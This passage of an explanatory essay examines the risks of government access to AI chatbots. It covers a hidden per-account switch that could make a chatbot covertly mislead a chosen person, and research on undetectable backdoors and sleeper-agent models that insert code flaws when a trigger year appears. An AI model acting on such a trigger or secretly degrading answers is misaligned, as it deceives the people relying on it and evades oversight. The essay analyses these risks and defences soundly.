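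A thief with a stolen login could have the model write scam scripts until somebody noticed. The company could then cancel the login, which makes this much less serious than a theft of the weights. It could also log each officer's requests and limit their number. An agency that insisted on running its own copy, where the company couldn't monitor it, would lose these protections.

The number of users also tends to grow. Police came to rely heavily on geofence warrants once Google began answering them, and Pfefferkorn warns AI companies not to let the same happen with searches of prompts. Access to Mythos has also widened. TechSpot reports that about 150 organisations received a preview in April, and by November Anthropic had expanded two application programmes. Anthropic had good reasons for this, since the early users reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems. A fraud squad's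 version would probably spread for good reasons too, with the tax office asking for it next and then the benefits agency.

The hidden change for one suspect has a different weakness. It requires a switch that alters how the chatbot treats a chosen account, and that switch could be turned on for any account. A dishonest employee or a hacker might use it to make the chatbot give a politician or a business rival bad advice. The victim would probably never notice, because chatbots make mistakes anyway.

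People might also stop trusting the chatbot if they learned that such a switch existed. Pfefferkorn notes that downloads of Claude surged after Anthropic stood up to the Pentagon, which suggests that some users care how a company responds to government pressure, although publicity may explain part of the surge. Better evidence would be what users do after a company gives in, but nobody has measured that for a chatbot.

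### Backdoors that nobody can find

A company could also put the hidden change into the model itself instead of using a switch on the server. Researchers call this a backdoor. The model behaves normally until it receives a secret signal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that some backdoors are infeasible to detect.

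"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main results about classifiers, such as a model that decides whether to approve a loan. First, whoever trains a classifier, of any kind, can plant a backdoor that only someone with a secret key can use. A tester who can only send the model inputs could not feasibly find even one on which it behaves differently from a version without the backdoor. Second, for certain simple types of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. This second result does not extend to large language models like Claude. The proofs assume that particular mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

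If only the holder of the key can use the backdoor, criminals won't find it by chance, and a government might see this as an answer to the cryptographers. But a thief could still steal the key, and every copy of the model would contain the backdoor. Juniper's customers were in a similar position with Dual EC until intruders replaced the parameter that determined who held the key.

In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built backdoors into language models that a defender could not feasibly trigger without the key, even with full access to the weights. The same year, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. In a follow-up, however, Anthropic researchers could usually tell from the models' internal activity when they were about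 to misbehave, although those models had not been designed to hide from such a check.

It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that this can work for some tasks with a convenient mathematical structure, but conversation is not known to be one of those tasks.

The Pentagon itself raised a version of this worry in the memo justifying Anthropic's label, which warned that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". The district court found nothing in the government's records to explain how Anthropic would have planted or used a backdoor, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are hard to inspect. The mathematics suggests that the general worry is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier. Foreign customers would have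 much more reason to worry if a government were known to order backdoors. A company could show them how it had trained its model, but for now it has no test that would prove that the model has no backdoors.
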